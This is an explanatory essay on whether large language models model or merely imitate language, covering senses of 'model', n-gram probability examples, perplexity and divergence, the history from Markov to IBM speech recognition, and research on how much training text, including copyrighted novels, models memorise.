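# Do large language models model language or only imitate it? What "modelling" means for systems that generate text

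## What "model" and "imitate" mean here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such programs. Their makers fit them to enormous collections of writing, and the output reads much as if a person had written it. Computational linguists, who study language with computers, built what they called language models for speech recognition and machine translation long before anyone could hold a conversation with one.

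Some people say that large language models model language, others say that they only imitate it, and the two descriptions appear to conflict. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) defends the first against critics who think that a program cannot legitimately model language without "deep structure" (roughly, the grammatical structure that some linguists believe lies beneath the surface of a sentence) or "grounding" (a connection between words and the things they stand for). Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs through rewards), told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview, *Richard Sutton*, that large language models "are about mimicking people". Patel objected that a program could hardly emulate trillions of words of Internet text without building a model of the world. Sutton answered that mimicking people's talk does not amount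 to building one.

Borchmann, however, is talking about a model of language and Sutton about a model of the world, so both could be right. In much of the wider dispute, people are likewise talking about different things. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, blame confusion in the debate on different conceptions of modelling. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), people who defend these programs as models of language do not mean the same thing by "model" as everyone else in the debate. The word "imitate" is not used much more consistently.

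### Three senses of "model"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* calls the word "highly ambiguous", and neither scientists nor philosophers have a uniform terminology for it. Arguments about language models mostly use three senses of the word.

A model can be a likeness, more or less faithful to the real thing. A model ship has the shape and proportions of a real ship, though not its size or materials, and it remains a model even if nobody ever looks at it. Most people probably have this sense in mind when they hear that a machine "models" language.

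A statistical model, by contrast, is a probability distribution fitted to data. The distribution consists of a set of possible outcomes and a probability for each. According to the University of Bath's *Chapter 3 Statistical models*, the statistician begins by ruling out many of the possible distributions. To model the heights of adults, for instance, a statistician might allow only bell-shaped curves, then use the measurements to set the curve's centre and width.

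In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig used a trillion words of English text to work out how often certain letters occur together. About 1.77 per cent of the words contain "ie" and 0.46 per cent contain "ei". Even after a "c", where the traditional rule calls for "ei", "ie" is more common by almost three to one (as in "science" and "ancient"). On these figures, the rule "i before e" is right 79 per cent of the time, and adding "except after c" lowers that to 75 per cent. Norvig's table of probabilities is a model of English spelling in the technical sense, although it looks nothing like English text. Norvig also grants that a much bigger table, covering every sequence of four letters, could predict spellings far better without giving any concise insight into how spelling works.

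Insight, or at any rate the drawing of conclusions, is the business of a scientific model: a representation that people use to find out about something else, which philosophers call its target. A map is one when a walker uses it to work out where the path meets the river. So is the equation for a swinging pendulum,

θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ,

where θ is the angle of the string from the vertical, θ″ the rate at which the angle's speed changes, l the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. From this one can work out, without touching a pendulum, that a string four times as long takes twice as long to complete a swing of the same width. The equation does not look like a pendulum. It even describes a pendulum without friction, which nobody has ever built.

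The senses overlap, and one object can be a model in more than one of them. If engineers tow the model ship through a tank to estimate the drag on the real ship, it becomes a scientific model as well as a likeness. But the likeness alone is not enough to produce the estimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out, multiplying the drag on a 1:100 model by a hundred does not give the drag on the ship, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that someone has to work out separately.

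One complaint about language models also rests on the difference between resembling something and teaching people about it. Cybernetic Forests' *Modeling Language with Plaster*, an essay on the plaster shapes that mathematicians once used in teaching, contrasts students who learned geometry by handling those shapes with chatbot users, who may have a very productive conversation but learn little about the structure of language. That seems true of users, but less clearly true of a researcher who experiments on the program, whose position is more like that of the engineer with the ship in the tank.

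Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, think the programs are called "models" for historical reasons. Nearly all of the leading programs use the transformer, a design for neural networks (large webs of simple calculations) that came out of research on language modelling. People now call anything with that design a model, whether or not they could say what it is a model of. Sun and colleagues also note that, in another dictionary sense, a model is the thing imitated, such as a person who sits for a painter. In that sense, the model is the human writing that the program imitates.

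### Three senses of "imitate"

The simplest kind of imitation is verbatim repetition, as when a child recites a poem. Anyone with access to a program's training text can search it to check whether the program's output repeats a passage word for word.

Recombination is making new output from pieces or patterns found in the training text. A cento, for example, is a poem made entirely of lines from other people's poems. The pieces can be of any size, and the criticism that a program "merely recombines" is weaker when they are small. Someone who pastes together whole paragraphs has written very little, but all speakers constantly put different words into familiar sentence patterns. Cybernetic Forests calls the large language model "a machine for turning language into more language", a phrase that would cover both cases. A critic who says that a program "merely recombines" therefore still has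 to say how large the pieces are.

Mimicry, finally, is output that resembles human language without what normally lies behind it, such as meaning or intent. The phrase "stochastic parrot", which critics of language models made famous in 2021, is mainly an accusation of mimicry. Comparing texts cannot establish mimicry, just as a recording of two people saying "I'm sorry" in the same tone will not show which one is sincere. The accusation therefore depends on what the critic believes is missing, and critics differ about this.

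Sutton's objection is that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a different objection at a symposium at MIT in 2011. According to the press report that Norvig quotes, Chomsky derided researchers who use statistics to produce behaviour that "mimics something in the world" without trying to understand what the behaviour means. In his view, these researchers have explained nothing. A program that answered Sutton's objection would not necessarily answer Chomsky's.

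### A made-up year of weather

Suppose a meteorologist goes through forty years of a town's records and finds that it rained on 60 per cent of the days after a wet day and 20 per cent of the days after a dry day. A short program can use those two figures to invent a year of weather. It goes through the year one day at a time, picking "wet" or "dry" at random with the probability set by the previous day. The result imitates the town's weather, with wet and dry spells of believable length, but the program produces no actual rain.

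The same program is also a statistical model, since it consists of probabilities fitted to data. An engineer planning a reservoir might also use it as a scientific model, to estimate the chance that a given dry day begins a run of at least ten. By the program's figures, that chance is 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 13 per cent. The estimate may be poor because the program ignores the seasons, but the program would still be a model. Climate scientists' general-circulation models are far more elaborate but also produce only simulated wind and rain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the standard cases of scientific modelling.

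The invented year imitates the weather. A program that printed the records for 1987 would be repeating them, and one that joined a March from one year to an April from another would be recombining them. The meteorologist's program does neither, because it stores two numbers and no records. It therefore both imitates and models the weather, and anyone who says that it *only* imitates needs a further argument.

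### Why the wording matters

Shardlow and Przybyła (2024) make a similar point about names at the start of *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a paper on whether chatbots could be conscious. They explain that a language model is a solution to one narrow problem, predicting how likely each piece of text is in a given context. They warn general readers that the name may wrongly suggest any trained program that deals with language, which would include a spam filter.

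Shardlow and Przybyła had a practical reason for defining the term at such length. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported on Blake Lemoine's work at Google with LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, and a public argument followed over whether LaMDA was sentient. There were also claims that it was a person and that it had a soul. Shardlow and Przybyła note that many of these claims came up as questions or possibilities, or in text that LaMDA had generated. Lemoine said his own opinions on the matter rested on his religious beliefs.

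Shardlow and Przybyła conclude that LaMDA cannot be conscious. Part of their argument depends on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, but they also make a separate argument about imitation. Early in the published conversation, they recount in the preprint, a user told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. A question like that pushes the program towards the answers a sentient speaker would give. LaMDA's developers had got it to speak as Mount Everest in a similar way. This seems a good reason to disregard the transcript as evidence of sentience. It is a weaker reason to conclude that LaMDA was not sentient, since leading questions also make human testimony unreliable.

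Specialists use loose wording as well. Shardlow and Przybyła read the first hundred abstracts from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. Of the 81 that dealt with language-modelling technology, 32 described models in human terms, such as "knows" or "understands". Other researchers will usually take this as shorthand, but members of the public may not. The word "imitates" can mislead in the other direction by suggesting that a model looks up old sentences and repeats them.

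### The basic vocabulary

A program cuts text into units called **tokens**, usually words or parts of words. A long word such as "unhappiness" might become three tokens. In 1913, the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov made the first study that counted which token followed which in a long text, using single letters as his tokens.

A **corpus** is a collection of texts, and the training corpus is the one engineers fit a model to. LaMDA's contained 1.56 trillion words. Every corpus has its own slant. For example, the training corpus for Meta's Llama 2 contained two trillion tokens, of which nearly 90 per cent were English and about 0.11 per cent Italian, according to figures cited in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026).

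**Parameters** are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Newton's law of gravitation has one, the gravitational constant, which physicists had to find by experiment. GePpeTto, an Italian language model from 2020 that was small even for its day, has 117 million, and LaMDA has 137 billion.

**Training** sets the model's parameters. The program receives a stretch of text from the corpus and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Saying that a model "learns" something is shorthand for the effect of these adjustments.

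A **base model** is a model that has had only this training. It continues the text it is given, so if someone types in a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

**Post-training** turns the base model into an assistant. According to Nissim, developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then adjust it using human preferences and, in newer systems, rewards for results that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or code that runs. People rated LaMDA's replies for qualities such as sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, and engineers used the ratings to make well-rated replies more likely. The examples need not come from people. For Alpaca, a widely used set of about 52,000 instructions and responses, people wrote 175 and a language model generated the rest.

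Post-training makes it harder to say what a system models. Sun and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a model of its training corpus as long as it was a base model. Post-training made it less representative of that corpus, for example by making it less offensive. They suggest that if it was a model of anything after that, it was an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant.

With these terms defined, the question divides into several that call for different kinds of evidence. Definitions and measurement can establish whether a system fits a distribution to text, and how closely. Searching the training corpus can show whether the system stores passages and repeats them. Tests on unfamiliar sentences and experiments on the network's internals bear on whether it learns structure, such as the grammar of a language, beyond which strings of words tend to go together. Experiments alone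 are unlikely to settle whether its output carries meaning, because philosophers and linguists disagree about what meaning requires. Two questions remain: what the system's target is (a corpus, a variety such as written English, or language in general), and whether people can use the system to draw sound conclusions about that target, as a scientific model requires.

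## A language model as a probability distribution over sentences

A string, in computational linguistics, is any finite sequence of tokens, and a language model is a probability distribution over strings. It gives every string w a probability P(w), which is never negative, and the probabilities of all the strings add up to exactly one:

Σ P(w) = 1

A language model is like a loaded die with a face for every possible string. The die has infinitely many faces, because a writer can always add another word to a sentence, so nearly all of them must come up extremely rarely. Even "the the the" has a face, although a good model of English would give it almost no probability. A modern model can treat an entire article as one string, but single sentences, with whole words as tokens, make simpler examples.

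P(w) measures only how likely a sentence is to occur, so a popular falsehood can be more probable than an obscure truth. Nor does it measure whether a sentence is grammatical. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that a high probability means a sentence is typical, not that it is correct, and that an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability.

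### Building the distribution from next-token probabilities

Nobody could write down a separate probability for every sentence. The chain rule of probability gets round this by splitting P(w) into one factor for each token:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × P(end | w₁ … wₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose one English sentence in 1,000 begins with "dogs", one in 50 of those has "bark" as its second word, and one in four of those ends there. The sentence "dogs bark" then has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/4, or one in 200,000.

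The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so it assumes nothing about language. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that it works for every distribution over finite strings. Conversely, a program that only predicts the next token also fixes a probability for each whole sentence, even if its makers never ask for one.

The last factor, the probability that the sentence ends, is easy to overlook. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, show why it is needed, using a language with two words, "a" and "b", that are equally likely at every step. With no end symbol, each of the four two-word sentences has a probability of 1/4, and each of the eight three-word sentences has a probability of 1/8. The probabilities add up to one for every sentence length, so the total across all lengths is infinite. With an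 end symbol, the probabilities of sentences of all lengths together add up to one.

An end symbol does not guarantee that the probabilities of all finite sentences add up to one. Cotterell and colleagues' lecture notes describe a coin that lands heads or tails with equal probability on the first toss. After heads, it lands heads forever. After tails, each further step is either another tails or the end of the game, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step add up to one, but the finite sequences have a total probability of only one half, because the other half belongs to the endless run of heads. A language model with this fault would sometimes generate text without ever stopping. According to Aboulalaâ, mathematicians have proved that the usual families of language models do not have this fault.

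Some well-known systems meet the definition only loosely. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, learns to fill in masked words using the words on both sides. Shardlow and Przybyła count this as language modelling because their definition allows context on either side of a token. But multiplying the probabilities for each gap does not give the probability of a sentence. In a language with just two sentences, "good morning" and "bonne nuit", used equally often, a perfect gap-filler would give "good" a probability of one before "morning", and "morning" a probability of one after "good". Multiplying these gives "good morning" a probability of one. "Bonne nuit" also gets one, so the total is two, although the probabilities in a distribution must add up to one. The gap-filler's probabilities would stay the same if "good morning" became nine times as common as "bonne nuit", so they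 leave out how common each sentence is, which a distribution over sentences has to include.

### From Pushkin's vowels to IBM's speech recogniser

Andrey Markov's 1913 letter counts grew out of a dispute about free will, which Hayes (2013) recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain*. The Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov had based a theological argument for free will on the law of large numbers, by which averages settle down as observations accumulate. He believed that the law held only for independent events. Since crime statistics follow it, he reasoned, the acts behind them must be independent of one another and therefore free. Markov set out to show that dependent events can follow the law as well.

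Markov proved this first and then looked for an example, which he found in Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. He took the first 20,000 letters, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and marked each as a vowel or a consonant. There were 8,638 vowels. If each letter were independent of the one before, about 3,731 of the neighbouring pairs should have been two vowels, but he counted only 1,104. By his totals, the next letter was a vowel about 13 per cent of the time after a vowel and about 66 per cent after a consonant.

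Those two percentages are a statistical model of Pushkin's text, just as two rainfall figures can be a model of a town's weather. Markov himself was not interested in what the percentages meant for language. According to Link in *Traces of the Mouth*, he wanted to check his theory and made no further comment on the findings.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a study of how to send messages efficiently, Shannon (1948) represented the source of a message as a random process that emits one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. He counted written English, German and Chinese among such sources. He then produced a series of samples to show how closely simple processes could approach English. Letters drawn with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Words drawn with probabilities that depended on the previous word gave "the head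 and in frontal attack on an English writer". Shannon observed that each sample made reasonable sense over about twice the range used to construct it, and concluded that a complex enough process would represent a source satisfactorily. He stated that the meaning of messages did not matter to the engineering problem.

Engineers, linguists and psychologists commonly used such models in the 1950s. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Noam Chomsky then argued that such processes could not fully model what speakers know about grammar, and many linguists ignored statistical work for decades.

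The name "language model" comes from speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took charge of IBM's speech group in 1972. His group treated the problem as one of decoding a noisy message. The machine receives a sound signal A and has to find the words W that the speaker most probably said. By Bayes' rule, these are the words that make

P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words, and the part of the system that estimated it was the acoustic model. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, and the part that estimated it was the language model. IBM "invented" both terms, Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled.

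Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why a speech recogniser needs both an acoustic model and a language model with the sentence "I will be back soonish", which sounds much like "I will be bassoon dish". Suppose a recording fits the second sentence twice as well as the first, but the first is ten thousand times as probable as a piece of English. Multiplying acoustic fit by probability then favours the first sentence by five thousand to one. The language model's job was to estimate how likely each sentence was, without reference to any sound.

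IBM's researchers began with sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 they moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to work out how to estimate P(W). Jelinek thought the right approach should involve English grammar. One of the group's linguists had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did, so the group counted three-word sequences instead.

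According to Jurafsky and Martin, IBM's researchers used "language model" for everything that influences the probabilities of word sequences, including grammar, meaning, topic and even the characteristics of the speaker. Their work with three-word sequences therefore doesn't show that they mistook such sequences for language. Jelinek elsewhere defined the language model as the mechanism that can assign a value P(W) to any string of words, a definition that puts no limit on how the mechanism works.

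### A model of two sentences

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. A bigram model looks back one word and a trigram model looks back two. To fit a bigram model, one counts how often each word follows each other word and divides:

P(cat | the) = (number of times "the cat" occurs) / (number of times "the" occurs)

Suppose the whole training corpus is "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird". "The" occurs four times, followed twice by "cat", once by "dog" and once by "bird". "Cat" occurs twice, once before "saw" and once at the end of a sentence.

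| Previous word | Next token and its probability |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | the: 1 |
| the | cat: 1/2; dog: 1/4; bird: 1/4 |
| dog | chased: 1 |
| chased | the: 1 |
| cat | saw: 1/2; end: 1/2 |
| saw | the: 1 |
| bird | end: 1 |

The chain rule now gives a probability for any sentence. For "the dog chased the cat" it is

1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

and for "the cat saw the bird" it is

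1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16.

"The dog chased the bird" does not occur in the corpus, but its probability is

1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16,

the same as for each training sentence. A program that merely stored the corpus would behave differently. Its list would give each of the two stored sentences a probability of 1/2 and the new sentence zero.

The model's probabilities add up to one. Every possible sentence is a chain of pieces that each begin with "the", and a sentence with k pieces has probability (1/4)ᵏ. There are two sentences with one piece ("the cat" and "the bird"), four with two pieces, eight with three, and so on. These groups have total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one.

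This sum also shows how crude the model is. Half of its probability goes to "the cat" and "the bird", which are not sentences, because the model looks back only one word and cannot take account of whether a verb has already appeared. The two training sentences together get 1/8 of the probability, and the other 7/8 goes to strings that are not in the corpus. The model can fairly be said to recombine the corpus rather than copy it, since every pair of neighbouring words in every string it allows comes from the training text.

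With more text, the same counting picks up more varied facts. Jurafsky and Martin give bigram figures from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California. The word after "want" was "to" 66 per cent of the time, which reflects English grammar. "Chinese" followed "want" about six times as often as "English" did, which reflects what people in Berkeley liked to eat. The model stores both facts as numbers in a table, without marking one as grammar and the other as taste.

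### Sentences with a probability of zero

"The bird saw the cat" is as good a sentence as any in the example, but its probability is zero because "saw" never follows "bird" in the corpus, and one zero factor makes the whole product zero. Jelinek's group ran into the same problem. People constantly said three-word sequences that were missing from the training text, and each time the recogniser was bound to make a mistake.

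The remedy is smoothing, which takes a little probability from sequences that occurred and gives it to sequences that did not. The simplest version adds one to every count. "Bird" occurs once in the example, before the end of a sentence, and there are seven tokens that could in principle follow it (six words and the end symbol). Adding one to each count gives the end symbol 2/8 and everything else, including "saw", 1/8. Working through the whole sentence in the same way gives

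1/3 × 2/11 × 1/8 × 1/4 × 3/11 × 2/9 = 1/8,712.

That is small, but 72 times the probability of the jumble "saw bird cat the the".

Adding one is far too generous to the unseen, however. It cuts the probability of "the dog chased the bird" from 1/16 to 1/5,808. In the restaurant corpus it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 66 to 26 per cent. Jelinek's group used a better method, interpolation, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

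P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁ w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a relative frequency in the training text, and the three weights λ add up to one. If a three-word sequence is missing from that text, its last two words may still occur together, and its final word will at least occur somewhere.

Even good smoothing cannot account for similarities in what words mean. In the add-one model, "dog" and "saw" are equally probable after "bird" because neither ever followed it. The model cannot use the fact that birds, like cats, can see.

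Using more of the preceding tokens does not help, because longer sequences are rarer. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens, of which 29,066 are distinct. These could form about 844 million different pairs, so nearly all possible pairs are missing from the works. Jurafsky and Martin fitted a 4-gram model to them. In that model, only six tokens can follow "It cannot be", and one of the sentences it produced, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. As n grows, an n-gram model gradually becomes a stored list of sequences from the corpus.

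Neural networks deal with both difficulties. For each context, the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

P(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Since the exponential of any number is positive, no token has a probability of zero. More importantly, the network first condenses the context into a list of numbers, and it learns to give similar lists to contexts that have similar continuations. Aboulalaâ explains that this lets the network apply what it learns in one context to contexts that never occurred in training. Given enough text in which "bird" and "cat" appear in similar places, a network can give "saw" a higher probability than "dog" after "the bird", even if neither "the bird saw" nor "the bird dog" occurred in training. A table of counts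 cannot do this because it treats "bird" and "cat" as unrelated symbols.

### Measuring the fit

To measure how well a model fits some text, one adds up how surprising each token is to it. In this technical sense, the surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A certainty has zero bits of surprise, a token with a probability of 1/2 has one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/4 has two. The cross-entropy of a model on a text of N tokens is the average:

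H = −(1/N) log₂ P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)

where n is the same number N. In the two-sentence example, "the dog chased the bird" has two bits of surprise at "dog", two at "bird" and none elsewhere, which makes four bits. There are six tokens, counting the end symbol, so the cross-entropy is 4/6, or about 0.67 bits per token.

Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy. Here it is 2^0.67, or about 1.59. A model that always gave k tokens an equal chance of coming next would have a perplexity of k, so this model's average uncertainty is equivalent to about one and a half equally likely tokens. The perplexity is low because, in most positions, only one token can come next.

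Real text is much harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the frequency of single words had a perplexity of 962. The bigram model had a perplexity of 170, and the trigram model 109, or about 6.8 bits per word. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. A lower perplexity usually accompanies better speech recognition or translation, but does not guarantee it.

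The test has to use text that the model did not see in training. On the two training sentences, copying from the stored list gives one bit of surprise per sentence and a perplexity of about 1.12, which is the best possible score and well below the bigram model's 1.59. On the new sentence "the dog chased the bird", copying gives infinite surprise, the worst possible score. If test sentences leak into the training corpus, a model can score well by having stored them.

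This matters for large language models because training lowers cross-entropy on the training corpus. The distribution with the lowest possible cross-entropy there is the corpus itself, so the training objective, taken to its limit, leads to the stored list. A model stays short of that limit because it has limited parameters and limited training, and because the network treats similar contexts alike. Researchers have to measure how close a real model comes to the limit.

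Cross-entropy has two components. Let p be the true distribution of the language and q the model. Then

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, the average surprise when sentences come from p and the model is q. H(p) is the entropy of the language, or how unpredictable it would be even to a perfect model. Jurafsky and Martin explain entropy with a race between eight horses. If the horses are equally likely to win, reporting the winner takes three bits on average. If one horse wins half the time, another a quarter of the time, and so on down to four outsiders with a 1/64 chance each, a code with shorter messages for the favourites needs only two bits on average.

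D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the language:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language's distribution p and the model's distribution q is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of p plus this divergence because a sentence's surprise under the model, log₂(1/q), equals log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q), and averaging these two terms over p gives the entropy and the divergence.

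Suppose that speakers of the miniature language say only "the dog chased the cat", "the dog chased the bird", "the cat saw the cat" and "the cat saw the bird", all equally often. The entropy is two bits per sentence. The bigram model gives each of these sentences a probability of 1/16, so its cross-entropy is four bits, and the divergence is the remaining two. The divergence arises because the model assigns three quarters of its probability to strings that nobody says. Suppose instead that speakers say only the two training sentences. The entropy falls to one bit and the divergence rises to three, but the cross-entropy is still four. Someone who measured only the cross-entropy could not tell which of the two languages people spoke, or how far the model was from it.

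### Resnik's definition and the "true" distribution

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, and a language model as another such distribution created to approximate the first. The smaller the divergence between the two, the better the model. Resnik, a computational linguist, argues that harmful biases are unavoidable in these systems because a good approximation to what people write will include their prejudices. To support this argument, he stresses that large language models are "just language models" with more text, more parameters and better architectures.

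On this definition, a large language model is a model of language, but so is the bigram table above. The stored list is also a valid distribution, so it too would count as a model if someone offered it as an approximation, though a terrible one. The definition therefore cannot be used to refute a critic who says that a system merely copies. The evidence against copying has to come from how well the system fits new text and how it achieves that fit. Resnik rejects the belief that these systems "merely mimic training data" and attributes their power to the generalisations they form in compressing it.

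A more basic objection is that nobody has ever observed the "true" distribution of a natural language such as English. Jelinek's group knew the distribution for their artificial grammar because they had written the grammar themselves, and in that case the language model was exactly right. Resnik concedes that no one can know the true distribution, and says that in practice researchers take a very large sample of text and assume it came from that distribution.

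It is not obvious what "the true distribution" refers to. Aboulalaâ, who distinguishes it from both the corpus and the model, describes it as the relative frequency of a sequence among all the passages ever produced in the language. Taken literally, that would give every sentence nobody has yet written a probability of zero, and the distribution would be just a longer stored list of existing sentences. The definition has to mean something like the hypothetical frequency with which people would write a sentence if they went on writing indefinitely.

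The usual method of estimating cross-entropy from one long text assumes that the statistics of the language do not drift, which Jurafsky and Martin say is false of natural language. Shannon noted a related difficulty in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), where he wrote that the statistics of longer stretches of text become "more erratic and uncertain" and depend more on the type of text. So there may well be many distributions that a model could target, rather than one.

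The objection does less damage to comparisons between models. If two models, q₁ and q₂, face the same test text, the unknown entropy of the language is part of both cross-entropies and cancels when one subtracts:

H(p, q₁) − H(p, q₂) = D(p‖q₁) − D(p‖q₂)

So the *Wall Street Journal* figures are good evidence that the trigram model is closer than the bigram model to whatever process produces that newspaper's text. Weather forecasts can be compared in a similar way. Nobody has observed the true probability of rain tomorrow, but scoring two forecasters over a few hundred days can show which is better. The scores don't measure how much better a forecaster could be. For the same reason, a researcher can show that one language model fits new English text better than another, but not how far the better model is from English.

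## How much training text a model stores

Language models store some of their training text, but how much they store varies widely from one text to another. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel but almost nothing of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although both books were in its training corpus.

### How a model can hold a passage

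The model consists only of parameters, so no file inside it contains the text of the novel. It stores a passage if, at each point in the passage, it gives the passage's next token a probability close to one. A program that starts from the opening words and keeps choosing likely tokens will then write out the rest. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", a fragment of the novel's first line. At each step after this fragment, Llama 3.1 70B gives by far the highest probability to the novel's next token.

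The probabilities have to be very high, because the probability of the whole passage is their product. For a passage of 50 tokens, or a few lines of print:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000000000000009 | about a quadrillion |

These figures apply when the program picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so it produces the whole passage every time if each correct token has a probability of 0.9. But greedy decoding can fail to produce a passage that random picking sometimes does. Suppose 49 of the 50 correct tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.4, while a wrong token in its place has 0.45. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token every time, but random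 picking produces the whole passage in about one try out of four.

A model comes to store a passage through ordinary training, which slightly raises the probability of the passage's tokens each time it appears. Most phrases continue differently in different texts, so the adjustments partly cancel out and several continuations remain likely. When the same few lines appear hundreds of times in the same order, the adjustments add up. According to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build models usually cannot say where in the parameters a particular passage is.

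### Testing for stored passages

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorisation for lawyers. A model has memorised a piece of training text if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. The paper distinguishes this from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to produce the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces it whether or not the user wanted it. On this definition, memorisation happens during training, so a model can have memorised a book even if nobody ever prompts the model.

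Researchers can't find a passage by inspecting a model's parameters, so they usually look for it in the output. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and counts a success if greedy decoding reproduces the remaining 50 exactly. The result for each passage is only yes or no, so the test doesn't distinguish a passage that the model produces in half of all random samples from one that it never produces.

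Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability that the model would produce the 50 tokens. One run of the model over the passage gives a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence, so they did not have to generate text thousands of times. They counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand tries, which is equivalent to about 87 per cent per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a probability of 35 per cent, so it would take about three tries to get the quotation.

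Both tests can miss stored text. A model that does not reproduce a passage from the passage's first 50 tokens might still reproduce it from a longer opening or a different prompt.

### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported three patterns that later researchers have relied on. Larger models memorise more of their training text, models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in the corpus, and prompting a model with more of a passage's opening makes it reproduce more of what it has memorised.

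Repetition in the training text can greatly increase how often a model reproduces a passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counted how often each test passage occurred in the training corpus of two open models. When a passage had occurred once, the models continued it correctly for 50 tokens in just under 1 per cent of tries. When it had occurred ten times or more, the rate was 45 per cent for one model and 48.5 per cent for the other. But only 26 of the thousand test passages were in that group, and text that recurs so often may include standard notices that are easy to predict anyway.

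A longer prompt can extract more of a text that the model has stored. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50-token passages from the novel, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token passages. They extracted only the copyright notice and some popular quotations from a novel published after the model was trained, however long the prompt.

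A model's size is a less reliable guide to how much it has memorised of an individual book. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 memorised far less overall than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model yielded slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did. Both amounts were well under 1 per cent.

### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers have used for training. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. In each book they tested overlapping passages that started ten characters apart, about 27,000 of them for *The Great Gatsby*.

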